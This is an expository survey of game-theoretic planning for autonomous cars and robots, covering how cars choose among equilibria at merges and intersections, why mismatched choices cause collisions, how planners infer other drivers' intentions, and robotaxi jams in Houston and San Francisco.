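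The controller computes plans for both cars, but a human opponent drives the other car. Even if the rounds settle on an equilibrium, the plan it computed for the opponent is still a forecast.

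## Cars that solve the same game and choose different equilibria

Even if every car solves the joint game exactly, with the correct payoffs and in time to act on the result, the cars can still collide if they choose different equilibria.

### Searching for a chosen equilibrium

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, by Avishav Engle and colleagues at the Technion, presents a planner that lets the user decide which equilibrium it returns. The user supplies a cost function for the whole group of cars, and the planner looks for the equilibrium that minimizes it.

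The planner starts from a graph of what one car can do. Each point in the graph is a possible state of the car, made up of its position, heading, speed and steering angle. A link joins two states if the car can get from one to the other in exactly one second. The graph for a two-lane road has 5,138 states and 39,618 links. Two cars on that road have about 26 million joint states and three cars about 136 billion, so the planner never writes out the joint graph. It explores parts of it with two nested searches:

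1. The outer search builds joint plans, which fix what every car does in each second. It always extends the partial plan that looks cheapest, judged by the overall cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come.
2. It drops any plan in which cars collide.
3. The inner search tests each remaining partial plan, one car at a time. It holds the other cars' motions fixed and looks for a cheaper way for this car to reach the same state at the same time.
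4. If it finds one, the partial plan is not an equilibrium, and the outer search drops it along with every longer plan that begins the same way.
5. The planner returns the cheapest plan that passes these tests and brings every car to its goal.

Step 4 avoids most of the computation. It is safe because a plan's cost is the sum of its costs in each second. If a car could reach the same state after three seconds at a lower cost, it could also lower the cost of any longer plan that starts the same way, without changing the rest. So no extension of the faulty plan can be an equilibrium.

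The inner search covers fewer plans than the definition of a Nash equilibrium, under which a car can switch to any other plan, including one that ends somewhere else. It also seems inconsistent with the published cost formula, which adds one unit per second for each car plus a penalty for being close to others. If the penalty is zero, all plans of the same length have the same cost for a car, so the inner search could never find a better one. The program presumably stops adding to a car's cost once it has reached its goal.

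Engle and colleagues timed the planner on a laptop. The table gives the solution times in seconds for a goal at distance 7, the only distance they used on every map.

| Map | Two cars | Three cars | Four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 0.007 | 0.037 | 1.53 |
| Two-lane road | 0.034 | 10.7 | not tested |
| Area with random obstacles | 0.051 | 15.1 | not tested |
| Racetrack | 0.097 | 60.3 | not tested |
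| Open area | 3.31 | 396 | not tested |

Planning is slowest in the open area because the cars have the most options there. Planning for a farther goal did not reliably take longer. One three-car problem on the racetrack took almost nine minutes. These times exclude building the graphs, which took several hours for one overtaking scenario, though a graph can be reused. The planner is fast enough for a car to use at a simple crossroads, but elsewhere a third car usually makes it too slow.

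### How priorities change the outcome

At a four-way intersection, one car crosses from left to right and another from bottom to top. The overall cost is αJ¹ + (1 − α)J², where J¹ and J² are the cars' own costs and α is a priority weight between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5 or more, Car 1 crosses first and Car 2 waits. When α is below 0.5, Car 2 crosses first and Car 1 waits. The road and the cars' own costs are the same in both cases, so the weight only determines which of the game's two equilibria the planner returns.

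On a three-lane highway, Car 1 has to cross Car 2's lane to reach Car 3's. When Engle and colleagues lowered Car 1's priority and raised the penalty for closeness, the planner returned four manoeuvres: an aggressive merge between the other cars, a milder version of it, a merge after yielding, and one that they call over-cautious. In another scenario, Car 1 wanted to overtake a slower car on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Depending on the same two settings, it overtook at the first opportunity, waited for the oncoming car to pass, or gave up. The penalty is part of each car's own cost function, so these outcomes are not all equilibria of one game. Cars that agreed on priorities but used different penalties would be solving different games.

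A priority weight can't make a car do something that no equilibrium allows. In a two-car race, the car with the higher priority took the inside line at the last turn and won, but Car 1 stayed blocked at the first turn however high its priority was.

### What happens when each car picks its favourite

Most of the mismatches that Engle and colleagues tested ended in collisions when the cars did not correct their plans while driving.

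In a further test, the cars replanned at every step. Each car observed where the others were and solved the game again with its own cost as the overall cost, so it chose the equilibrium that was best for itself. It then drove one step, assuming that the others would play their parts in that equilibrium. Almost all of the scenarios still ended in a collision, including the three-lane merge and the overtaking manoeuvre. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as a track where one car started far behind the other. In those cases, the mismatched plans resembled the ones the cars would have followed if they had all chosen the same equilibrium.

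They give no number of cases or collisions for either version, only "majority" and "almost all". The results still show that replanning can fail here for the same reason as when two cars both plan as leaders. At every step, each program again predicts that the other car will give way.

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, got a much better result with a different kind of mismatch. Their solver starts from a guess at all the cars' plans and improves it until no small change would help any car. It usually settles on the equilibrium closest to the guess. For one merge, 20 random guesses led to two solutions, which differed in which car went first. Two cars then each ran the solver separately, starting from deliberately very different guesses and replanning constantly. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars began with plans from different equilibria, but the number of mismatched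 runs soon fell to 2.

In one of these runs, each car planned to let the other go first, but within 0.2 seconds both plans had the car on the ramp going first. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that one equilibrium can disappear as the cars move, for example because a car can no longer brake hard enough to carry it out. In the runs where the conflict was not resolved, each car kept to its own plan instead of switching back and forth. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car in this situation should identify which equilibrium the other is following and switch to it.

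The cars in the Technion test disagreed because each followed a permanent rule that put itself first, whereas those in the ALGAMES test had no such preference and disagreed only while both solutions remained open. Replanning can therefore resolve an accidental mismatch, but it is much less likely to help when two manufacturers have programmed their cars to favour their own passengers.

Engle and colleagues believe that equilibrium mismatch could also explain some accidents between human drivers. They cite statistics showing that misjudging another driver's path or speed was a factor in at least 13% of accidents in the United States and 11% of fatal accidents in the United Kingdom. Their explanation is a conjecture, because the statistics do not distinguish drivers who expected the other car to give way from drivers who meant to give way but misjudged the other car's speed.

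### Letting the car in front choose

To avoid mismatches, the cars need a rule for choosing an equilibrium before they meet. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, propose one for 12-centimetre miniature race cars. In their example, a red car is slightly ahead of a yellow one, and each can drive straight on or swerve left. Each also has a path that leaves the track, which neither would choose. The payoffs are the distances in metres each car would reach along the track, with the red car's payoff first. A collision gives both −1.

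| | Yellow swerves | Yellow drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Red swerves | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Red drives straight | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one car drives straight and the other swerves. If each car assumes its preferred equilibrium, both drive straight and crash. The possible gain for each car is about 5 centimetres.

Liniger and Lygeros suggest that racers agree in advance on "rules of the road". Under their rule, if a game has several equilibria, the cars play the one that is best for the car in front. Here the red car drives straight and the yellow car swerves. The rule also reduces computation. As long as the car behind has a safe response to the leader's favourite path, the leader can choose that path as if it were alone on the track, and the follower can then choose its best response. They prove that the result is both a Nash equilibrium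 and the solution of the leader-follower model.

They also show that cars can crash at an equilibrium. In another racing situation, the cars choose paths that collide, and this is an equilibrium because neither car can avoid the collision by changing only its own path. The same game has a safe equilibrium that is better for both, so any sensible rule for choosing between them would pick the safe one.

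To use the rule, the cars must agree on which of them is in front. This is easy when one is clearly ahead. If they are nearly level, small position errors can make each car estimate that it is in front, and both then drive straight. Kataria and colleagues' scale cars collided in the same way when both acted as leaders. On public roads, the rule would often have to use legal right of way instead of position, because a car on a ramp may have to yield even if it is slightly ahead.

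### Choosing the lowest total cost

Another rule is to pick the equilibrium with the lowest social cost, which is the sum of all the drivers' costs. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) uses this rule in a planner for dense traffic. The planner lists what its own car could do over the next 5 seconds, such as aiming for a particular gap, changing lanes or edging towards the lane line to see how others react. It treats the surrounding cars as a single opponent that either yields or asserts itself. It simulates every combination, calculates the costs and picks the equilibrium with the lowest total. If there is no equilibrium, it acts as the follower.

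In 500 simulations per setting, each from random starting positions, the planner always found an equilibrium. The equilibrium it selected always matched the solution of a leader-follower game in which either its own car or the surrounding cars led. So in these merges, choosing the equilibrium with the lowest total cost amounted to deciding which cars should lead.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the planner in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, where the car had 100 metres to merge. They compared it with a planner that always acts as the leader and with EPSILON, which simulates how others would react and chooses the path that scores best for its own car. Each figure comes from 200 runs.

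| Planner | Collisions at about 5 m/s | Collisions at about 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium with the lowest total cost | 1% | 5% |
| Always the leader | 6% | 11% |
| EPSILON | 2% | 30% |

The merging times were similar, so the planner did not avoid collisions simply by waiting longer. But one collision in every 20 merges is far too many for a real road. The test also doesn't show that the rule prevents mismatches, because the surrounding cars did not solve a game. They followed a standard model, keeping a safe distance and predicting that the merging car would hold a constant speed.

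Two cars can coordinate with this rule only if both know all the costs and measure them on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues' planner multiplies the cost of each of the other cars' actions by one minus the probability it assigns to that action. Suppose that yielding would cost the others 6 and asserting themselves would cost them 4. If the planner assigns a 70% probability to yielding and 30% to asserting, these costs become 1.8 and 2.8, so yielding now has the lower cost. A car that assigned different probabilities would be solving a different game and might choose a different equilibrium.

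Even cars that agree on every cost may find two equilibria with the same total cost, as in the Go/Yield merge. This tie occurs at the nested-search planner's intersection when α is 0.5, and the planner lets Car 1 go first. If each car's software labels its own car Car 1, both cars go.

### A shared potential function

In a potential game, a single function keeps track of every player's incentives. Whenever a player changes their action, this function changes by the same amount as their own cost. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, use a driving game with this property. Each car's cost has two parts:

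Vᵢ = α Vᵢˢᵉˡᶠ(uᵢ) + β Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is car i's plan. The self term depends only on that plan, for example on how far the car's speed is from the speed it wants. The other terms depend on pairs of cars, for example on how close they get, and each pair's term is the same for both cars, so Vᵢⱼ = Vⱼᵢ. The potential function adds up all the self terms and counts each pair once:

Φ = α Σᵢ Vᵢˢᵉˡᶠ(uᵢ) + β Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ)

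If car i changes its plan, the only terms of Φ that change are its self term and the pair terms that include it, and these are exactly the terms in its own cost. At the joint plan with the lowest Φ, no car can lower its own cost by changing its plan alone, because that would lower Φ too. This joint plan is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, and the cars can find it by solving one optimisation problem instead of a game.

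This also gives the cars a rule for selecting an equilibrium, which is to take the one with the lowest Φ. The cars may want to drive at different speeds, but they must know each other's desired speeds and use the same weights α and β. The two vehicles in each pair must also penalize closeness equally, which seems doubtful for a motorcycle and a lorry.

Minimizing the potential and minimizing the social cost can pick different equilibria of the same game. Suppose that if A goes first, the delay costs B 5 and the closeness costs each car 1. If B goes first, the delay costs A 2 and the closeness costs each car 3. The total cost is 7 if A goes first and 8 if B does, so the social-cost rule picks A to go first. The potential counts the closeness cost once instead of once per car, so it is 6 if A goes first and 5 if B does, and the potential rule picks B. If A's maker used the social cost and B's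 maker used the potential, both cars would go, even though both rules are reasonable and both cars know all the costs. In the Go/Yield merge, the potential can't decide which car goes first either, because it is the same for both pure equilibria.

Liu and Liu tested their method on five simulated cars at an intersection, planning 2.4 seconds ahead and replanning every 0.24 seconds. To save time, the program starts from its last solution and improves it only a few times at each step. The solutions were accurate while the cars were far apart, but the errors grew by several orders of magnitude when the cars reached the middle of the intersection and the game began to change quickly. One program computed all five plans. If each car ran its own copy from a different starting point, the errors could differ between cars in the middle of the intersection, where the cars most need to agree.

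### Sharing the room between cars

Cars that agree on who goes first can still disagree about how much room each should make if collision avoidance is a fixed limit rather than a cost. Suppose cars A and B must widen the gap between them by 2 metres, and each car's cost is the square of the distance it contributes. Each car's best response is to contribute whatever the other does not, so each of the infinitely many ways to split the 2 metres is an equilibrium. If each car expects the other to contribute 1.5 metres, each contributes 0.5 and the gap widens by only 1 metre.

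The ALGAMES solver chooses among such equilibria without an explicit rule. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show that, at any solution it finds, both cars would benefit equally from a slight reduction in the required space, so in the example each opens 1 metre. They describe this as a kind of fairness, but the split depends on how each car's costs are weighted. If A's effort is weighted double, A opens about 0.67 metres and B about 1.33. A manufacturer could exploit this by exaggerating the weight on braking in its cars' cost functions.

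### Choosing with a traffic light or an arbitrator

Engle and colleagues point out that an outside arbitrator could set the overall cost, for instance to reflect right of way, so that all the cars would look for the same equilibrium. They also mention correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the advice. A traffic light works much like this. If a signal at the Go/Yield merge gives A a green light half of the time and B the other half, each driver gets 2 on average, compared with 1/8 in the mixed equilibrium. A driver with a green light does best to go, knowing that the other has a red one, and a driver with a red light does best to wait.

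### Hedging against the other side's departures

A driver can also prepare for the chance that the other side will not follow the expected equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player chooses what works best against the worst thing the others might do within a set distance of their equilibrium behaviour. When the other side has two possible actions, that distance, ε, can be the amount by which the probability of either action may shift. The result is a Nash equilibrium if ε is 0, and if ε is large enough, each player guards against the worst that the others could do.

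In their example, an automated car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the car maintains its speed and the family crosses, they collide, and the car gets −50 and the family −100. If the car decelerates and the family crosses, they still collide, but both lose much less. The car gets 0 if it stops. If the family waits, the car gets a positive payoff for maintaining its speed and a smaller one for decelerating. The family gains by crossing safely and loses a little by waiting.

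The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, and in the other, the car stops and the family crosses. Both depend on the other side playing its part exactly. A 3% chance that the family steps out lowers the car's expected payoff for maintaining its speed by 1.5 points, enough to make decelerating better. The table leaves out a mixed equilibrium, which disappears at 11%.

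| Departure that each side guards against (ε) | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Up to 3% | Car maintains speed, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 3% to 11% | Car decelerates, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 11% to 65% | Car decelerates, family waits |
| 66% or more | Car stops, family waits |

Over a wide range of ε, only one equilibrium is left, so the two sides don't need a rule about who goes first. They do need to know each other's payoffs and guard against departures of roughly size ε. The remaining equilibrium, in which the car slows down, is not a Nash equilibrium, because a car certain that the family would wait would do better not to slow down. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate here too, though they have no data on drivers. If both sides are too cautious, the car stops and the family also waits.

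The same method helps much less in the Go/Yield merge. If A expects B to yield but allows for a chance ε that B goes, A's payoff from going is at least 3 − 23ε. A's safest choice is to go with probability 1/24, which gives an average payoff of 1/8 whatever B does. Going is better as long as ε is below 1/8, and the same applies to B, so both pure equilibria remain and the drivers still have to choose one. Above 1/8, the only equilibrium is for each driver to go with probability 1/24, and both cars wait 92% of the time.

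Hedging works better at the crossing because the car can slow down, which delays it only a little if the family waits and makes a collision much less serious if they don't. In the merge table, drivers can only go or yield, but a real driver can ease off slightly and see what the other car does.

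## Robots and cars that infer what others want and which equilibrium they expect

At a real merge, A can watch B for a second or two before committing, and B's motion in that time is evidence about two things. One is B's preferences, for example whether B is in a hurry or happy to let people in. The other is which equilibrium B is acting on, meaning whether B expects to pass before A or after. As in the Go/Yield merge, A can know B's preferences without knowing which equilibrium B expects.

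### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to measure how people weigh their own rewards against those of others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought the measure into a game-theoretic driving model. They express it as an angle φ. If r₁ is a driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's, the driver maximises

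g₁ = cos(φ) r₁ + sin(φ) r₂

At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. At −45° the driver wants their own reward to exceed the other's by as much as possible. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about 40% of people are individualistic (near 0°) and about 50% are prosocial (near 45°).

If B in the Go/Yield merge follows this formula, the angle changes how sure B must be that A will wait.

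| B's orientation | Angle | B goes if the chance that A goes is |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | anything, even 100% |
| Egoistic | 0° | below 12.5% |
| Prosocial | 45° | below 8.3% |
| Altruistic | 90° | below 4.2% |

An altruistic B is more cautious but still goes if A is certain to wait, because neither driver benefits if both wait. The merge still has both pure equilibria at every angle from about −42° to 90°, so A could know B's angle exactly and still not know who will go first. The competitive driver, at −45°, is an odd exception. At that angle the formula counts only the difference between the two payoffs, and a crash is equally bad for both drivers, so B would rather crash than yield.

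SVO is more useful where one driver loses by giving way. In Schwarting and colleagues' main example, an automated car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. An egoistic oncoming driver has no reason to brake, while a prosocial one may slow down to open a gap. The car estimates the angle as follows:

1. Beforehand, the researchers learn from recorded traffic how much drivers care about things like delay, comfort and distance to other cars.
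2. For each of a range of candidate angles, the program calculates the path that a driver with that angle would take.
3. It compares these paths with the one the driver is actually taking. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. It uses the likeliest angle to solve for a Nash equilibrium, which gives a forecast for the other driver and a plan for its own car.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the forecasts on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101 from the public NGSIM dataset. Their baseline treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Solving the game with egoistic drivers cut the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the encounter cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the encounter cut it by 25%. A 25% cut in squared error means the typical miss shrank by about 13%. The researchers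 also learned the drivers' rewards from NGSIM, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a different road.

### A trait that changes within seconds

In one of the recorded merges, the estimate for the main-road driver was egoistic at first, and the driver left no room for the merging car. About three seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to egoistic.

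Dai and colleagues accept that a changing SVO angle fits the data better, but they argue that if SVO is a person's preference, an altruist should not turn into an egoist a second later. They think a model should explain rapid changes through the driver's actions instead. When they estimated preferences for the drivers in Sugiyama's ring-road experiment, they kept each driver's preferences constant for 250 seconds, although drivers on a ring don't have to settle who goes first.

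The Go/Yield merge suggests another explanation for the change. An egoistic driver in that merge yields as soon as they expect the other car to go, so the main-road driver on Highway 101 may have wanted the same thing throughout and changed only who they expected to go first. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). The same people are presumably in both positions on different days, so the difference probably comes from their position on the road more than from their personality.

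A later experiment supports this. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a simple crossing game in pairs, one as a pedestrian and the other as a car. Each player began with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the car lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. The researchers calculated both players' SVO angles at every moment of 3,456 encounters. In the smoothest encounters, the sum of the two angles quickly reached about 90°, as one player claimed priority and the other gave way. In encounters that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90° because neither gave way. Here the angle describes the role a player takes in one encounter.

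Newer models still differ on how stable the angle is. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets it vary over time and combines it with a separate estimate of whether a driver intends to yield, while *SocialTraj* (2025) assumes it stays steady over short periods. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that an angle fixes only the ratio between two weights, so it cannot properly distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. It also argues that drivers rarely know where other cars are heading, so an altruistic driver can realistically look after another's safety and comfort but not their hidden goals.

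### Planning when the other driver's goal is uncertain

An estimate of a driver's goal can fit everything the driver has done so far and still be wrong. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, simulated an intersection where an oncoming car was equally likely to drive straight on or turn left across the automated car's path. The oncoming car moved in much the same way in both cases until it reached the intersection. Before then, a program that picks the best-fitting goal tends to choose "straight on" and drive ahead, and it may be too late to stop when the other car turns.

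Jain and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated encounters to produce a probability distribution over the other car's goals. They ran 1,500 trials with several planners. The table gives the collision rates for trials in which the other car turned left. A trial counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the automated car was given the other car's goal.

| What the planner assumes | Other car arrives first | Automated car arrives first |
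|---|---|---|
| A range of goals, weighted by probability | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The single most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The goal that best fits the motion, ignoring how common each goal is | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A goal drawn at random according to how common each goal is | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Planning for the goal that best fit the other car's motion was hardly better than planning for one drawn at random, without regard to that motion. Planning for the whole range of goals was the safest method. Its main drawback was that it was slightly overcautious in a few runs when the other car drove straight on.

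A car's motion doesn't always reveal its driver's preferences. In another of their simulations, a driver was stuck behind a slower car, so the car's speed didn't show how fast the driver wanted to go, and the network's estimate rightly stayed broad. Schwarting and colleagues found the same limit when they simulated a nearly altruistic driver with an angle of 80°. The estimate was vague until the two cars began to compete for space, converged quickly while they competed, and drifted afterwards.

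*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) describes a plan that starts with actions suited to every possible intention of another road user, then splits into one branch per intention when the intention becomes clear. At a merge, A could ease forward for a second and then either take the gap or drop back. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) extends the idea to several other road users whose intentions become clear at different times. With only one branching time, the car could commit while one of those intentions was still uncertain.

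### Updating a belief about who goes first

Suppose both drivers in the Go/Yield merge have the payoffs in the table, so A is unsure only about which equilibrium B expects. B is on the main road and has priority, so A starts with an 80% belief that B will go, or odds of 4 to 1. Every half second, A checks whether B is braking. Suppose drivers who mean to yield are braking in 60% of these checks, and drivers who mean to go are braking in 15%, perhaps because of traffic ahead.

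By Bayes' rule, each time A sees B brake, A multiplies the odds that B will go by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 15/60, or one quarter.

| Checks in which B was braking | Odds that B goes | Chance that B goes | A's payoff from going | A's payoff from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | −15.4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | −8.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% | −1.6 | 0.20 |
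| 3 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 1.6 | 0.06 |

After the third check, the chance that B goes is below 1/8, and going becomes A's best response. If B isn't braking at the next check, the odds that B goes are multiplied by 85/40, which raises the chance to 11.7%, just under 1/8. A second such check raises it to 22%. A never needs to find out what kind of person B is.

Three checks take 1.5 seconds. With a crash payoff of −200, A needs the chance to be below 1/68, and four checks bring it only to 1/65. A therefore needs a fifth check, which makes the wait 2.5 seconds, longer than the roughly 2.4 seconds the merging car had in the barrier merge.

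The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating each check as independent. A driver who starts to brake usually keeps braking for a second or more, whatever the reason. If all three checks reflect a single decision by B, they may provide little more evidence than one check would, and A's belief should stay near 50%.

### Strategy alignment

With more cars and continuous motion, a program must first find out what the equilibria are. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, built a planner that avoids an equilibrium mismatch by working out which equilibrium the others are following and joining it. It works as follows:

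1. The robot draws many rough starting plans at random, each covering all the players, and solves the game from each one. Different starting plans can lead to different equilibria. Every solution becomes a candidate, and all candidates start with the same weight.
2. Every 0.1 seconds, the robot updates each candidate's solution and calculates where everyone should be by now if the players were following it.
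3. It compares this with where everyone is, and multiplies the candidate's weight by the probability of a deviation of that size.
4. It merges candidates that have settled on the same equilibrium.
5. It plays its own part in the candidate with the highest weight, and returns to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are the same kind of update as in the Go/Yield example, with up to 150 candidates instead of two.

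Peters and colleagues simulated a robot and two people whose paths crossed in an open space. They found eight kinds of equilibrium. In six, the players pass through the middle one after another, with a different order in each. In the other two, all three circle around each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and these two have the lowest costs for everyone. The players would therefore still have to guess the direction even if they all followed a rule to choose the lowest-cost equilibrium.

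To test the predictions, the researchers ran 100 simulations in which the robot only observed the players. The robot had each player's destination, so it predicted the start and end of their paths well with or without inference. Inference considerably reduced the error in the middle of the paths, where the players pass each other, compared with a program that picked an equilibrium at random.

In another 100 simulations the robot took part, while the simulated people followed an equilibrium chosen at random. All three players had lower costs when the robot inferred that equilibrium than when it stuck to one it had picked at random. With five players the robot itself gained even more, since a random choice is less likely to match when there are more equilibria. This baseline is easy to beat, because a robot that commits to one of eight equilibria at random will usually be wrong. Peters and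 colleagues did not compare their method with simple anticipation, and they left tests with real people to future work.

The method is also slow with many players. For three players, updating one candidate takes just under 2 milliseconds, so 50 candidates just fit into the 0.1 seconds between steps. For five players, updating all 150 candidates took 19.7 seconds. The average fell to 3.2 seconds as the program merged and discarded candidates, which is still far too slow for a moving car.

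As Peters and colleagues point out, the robot can recognise an equilibrium only if one of its starting plans leads there. Suppose B makes room for A by moving one lane to the left without braking. If A considers only "B goes" and "B yields by braking", it grows surer that B will go each time it checks and sees no braking, so it waits beside an empty gap. The probabilities add up to 100% over the candidates A considers, so one can look almost certain even when all of them are wrong. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) gives an example from a chase, where the pursuer's solution has the evader turn right at a boundary and the evader's own solution has it turn left. The paper suggests solving the game several times at each planning step to find more than one equilibrium.

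### Starting from a norm

Peters and colleagues' robot initially treats no equilibrium as likelier than another. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) gave their robot a social norm to start from. In child psychology, parallel play means that children play beside each other but not together. Here, a person and a robot share a space but have separate goals, as drivers do.

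In their task, two simulated robot arms each had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere on the same surface. The program sampled seven movements for each arm and added the option of staying still, which gives 64 combinations. It found the Nash equilibria among them and dropped any that were worse for both arms than another equilibrium. It then multiplied two probabilities for each one that remained:

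- The norm favours the equilibrium in which the arm with the shortest clear path goes first.
- The personality estimate favours equilibria that suit the robot or equilibria that suit the other player, depending on how the other player has moved so far. At the start it has no effect.

Schwarting and colleagues represent a driver's personality in the driver's payoffs. In Bansal and colleagues' model, personality instead determines which equilibrium a player expects and doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish player is one who expects others to make way.

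They first ran 30 trials against simulated people, who were defensive, selfish or followed the norm. The simulation makes a safety stop when it halts the arms just before a collision. The full method needed fewer of these stops than a selfish robot or one that used only the norm, and it was about as fast. A purely defensive robot was safer still but took the longest.

The result changed with real people. Six participants controlled one arm with a gamepad and did six trials with each of three robots. The defensive robot took 36% longer than the selfish one to finish the whole task. The robot that inferred the equilibrium was fast but had the most safety stops, although the researchers had predicted fewer than for the selfish robot. People had fewer stops with the defensive and selfish robots as the trials went on, probably because they learned what those robots would do. With the inferring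 robot, stops increased at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a robot whose behaviour keeps changing is hard to adapt to, and that the robot could act faster than the people. Six participants are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people may find it harder to anticipate a robot that adapts to them.

Yang and colleagues had more success with norms in their crossing game. They compared encounters that went well with those that went badly and identified three principles. The outcome should become clear early, one player should claim priority while the other gives way, and the player with the advantage in position and speed should usually go first. They included these principles in instructions for a large language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small program to copy its decisions and had that program play against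 people.

Pairs that included this program scored 43% more in total than pairs of people, and nearly four times as much as pairs with a program whose instructions only described the task. They scored 12% more than pairs with a program that put avoiding collisions first, so caution alone accounts for much of the gain. The principle about advantage mattered most when a program played against a copy of itself. Without that principle the copies scored worse, because identical programs need some difference in their situations to take different roles.

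### When both sides are inferring

In the worked example, A learns from B's braking while B ignores A. Now suppose that B also watches A and starts with a 20% belief that A will go. That is above B's limit of 12.5%, so B brakes at first. Suppose too that B's checks find ramp drivers speeding up 60% of the time if they mean to go and 15% if they mean to wait. A holds a steady speed while collecting evidence, which looks to B like yielding. After one check, B's belief that A will go falls to 10.5%, so B stops braking and goes before A has made the three checks it needs.

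If A had edged forward instead, B's belief would have risen to 50% and B would have kept braking. So what there is to observe depends partly on A's own motion. Strategy alignment has a related weakness if every car uses it. Peters and colleagues assume that the people agree on an equilibrium and that the robot adapts to it, but two such robots would each wait for the other to show which equilibrium to follow.

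Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, argue that many methods go wrong by assuming that one side knows everything about the other. Jain and colleagues' simulations make this assumption, since the oncoming car knows the automated car's goal. It can bias the estimates, because a driver who is still working out what you want behaves differently from one who knows. In Soltanian and Zhang's method, each side estimates the other's preferences while modeling how the other is learning.

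*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) presents a method for estimating what each driver believes the other wants. In a simulation, two cars on a two-lane road aim for the same lane, but each is wrong about the other's target. They block each other, although they change lanes safely when their beliefs are correct. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's goals could conclude that both want to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues' method can instead attribute the deadlock to the drivers' mistaken beliefs.

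At first, their method estimated that each driver believed the other was heading for the middle of the road. This estimate explained the deadlock but was wrong. Khan and colleagues prove that the estimation problem can have several such locally best answers, even in simple games. When one car began to change lanes, the estimate of its driver's belief quickly became correct. The estimate of the other driver's belief never became fully correct, because once the cars had moved apart, that belief no longer affected how that driver's car moved.

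## Robotaxis that block each other and a method for breaking the tie

A robot that waits to see which equilibrium the others expect learns nothing if they are all waiting too. This is likely to happen when robotaxis from the same fleet meet, because they all run the same software. Bystanders have filmed several groups of driverless taxis stuck together in the street. Where the companies have explained what happened, the cause was usually something other than mutual waiting, although the videos look like Go/Yield merges in which nobody goes.

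### What stopped the cars

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Shuhao Qi and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for breaking ties between identical cars. It opens with two examples from the news, though neither is clearly a tie.

One case is a jam in Houston in September 2023, which Qi and colleagues describe as a deadlock at an intersection without signals. They cite a report from the local station KHOU 11 that shows cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. At the time, Cruise was carrying only employees and their friends and family in Houston, as Axios' *Scoop* (2023) explains. A witness said that three cars blocked three of the four lanes for about 15 minutes. The intersection did have traffic lights, but a storm had left them all stuck on red, according to FOX 26's *Self driving cars in Houston stop, block intersection after thunderstorm*.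 Cruise told the station that its cars had stopped for the signals, so each would have waited there even with no other robotaxi nearby.

The other example is a San Francisco parking lot used by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) describes two weeks in which the cars honked at each other day and night. In WLS-TV's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), Waymo explained that the cars had software meant to prevent low-speed collisions. A Waymo honks when another vehicle gets too close, for instance when a driver backs out of a parking space without looking, so in a lot full of Waymos, the cars set off each other's horns. The honking isn't evidence that any two cars were each waiting for the other.

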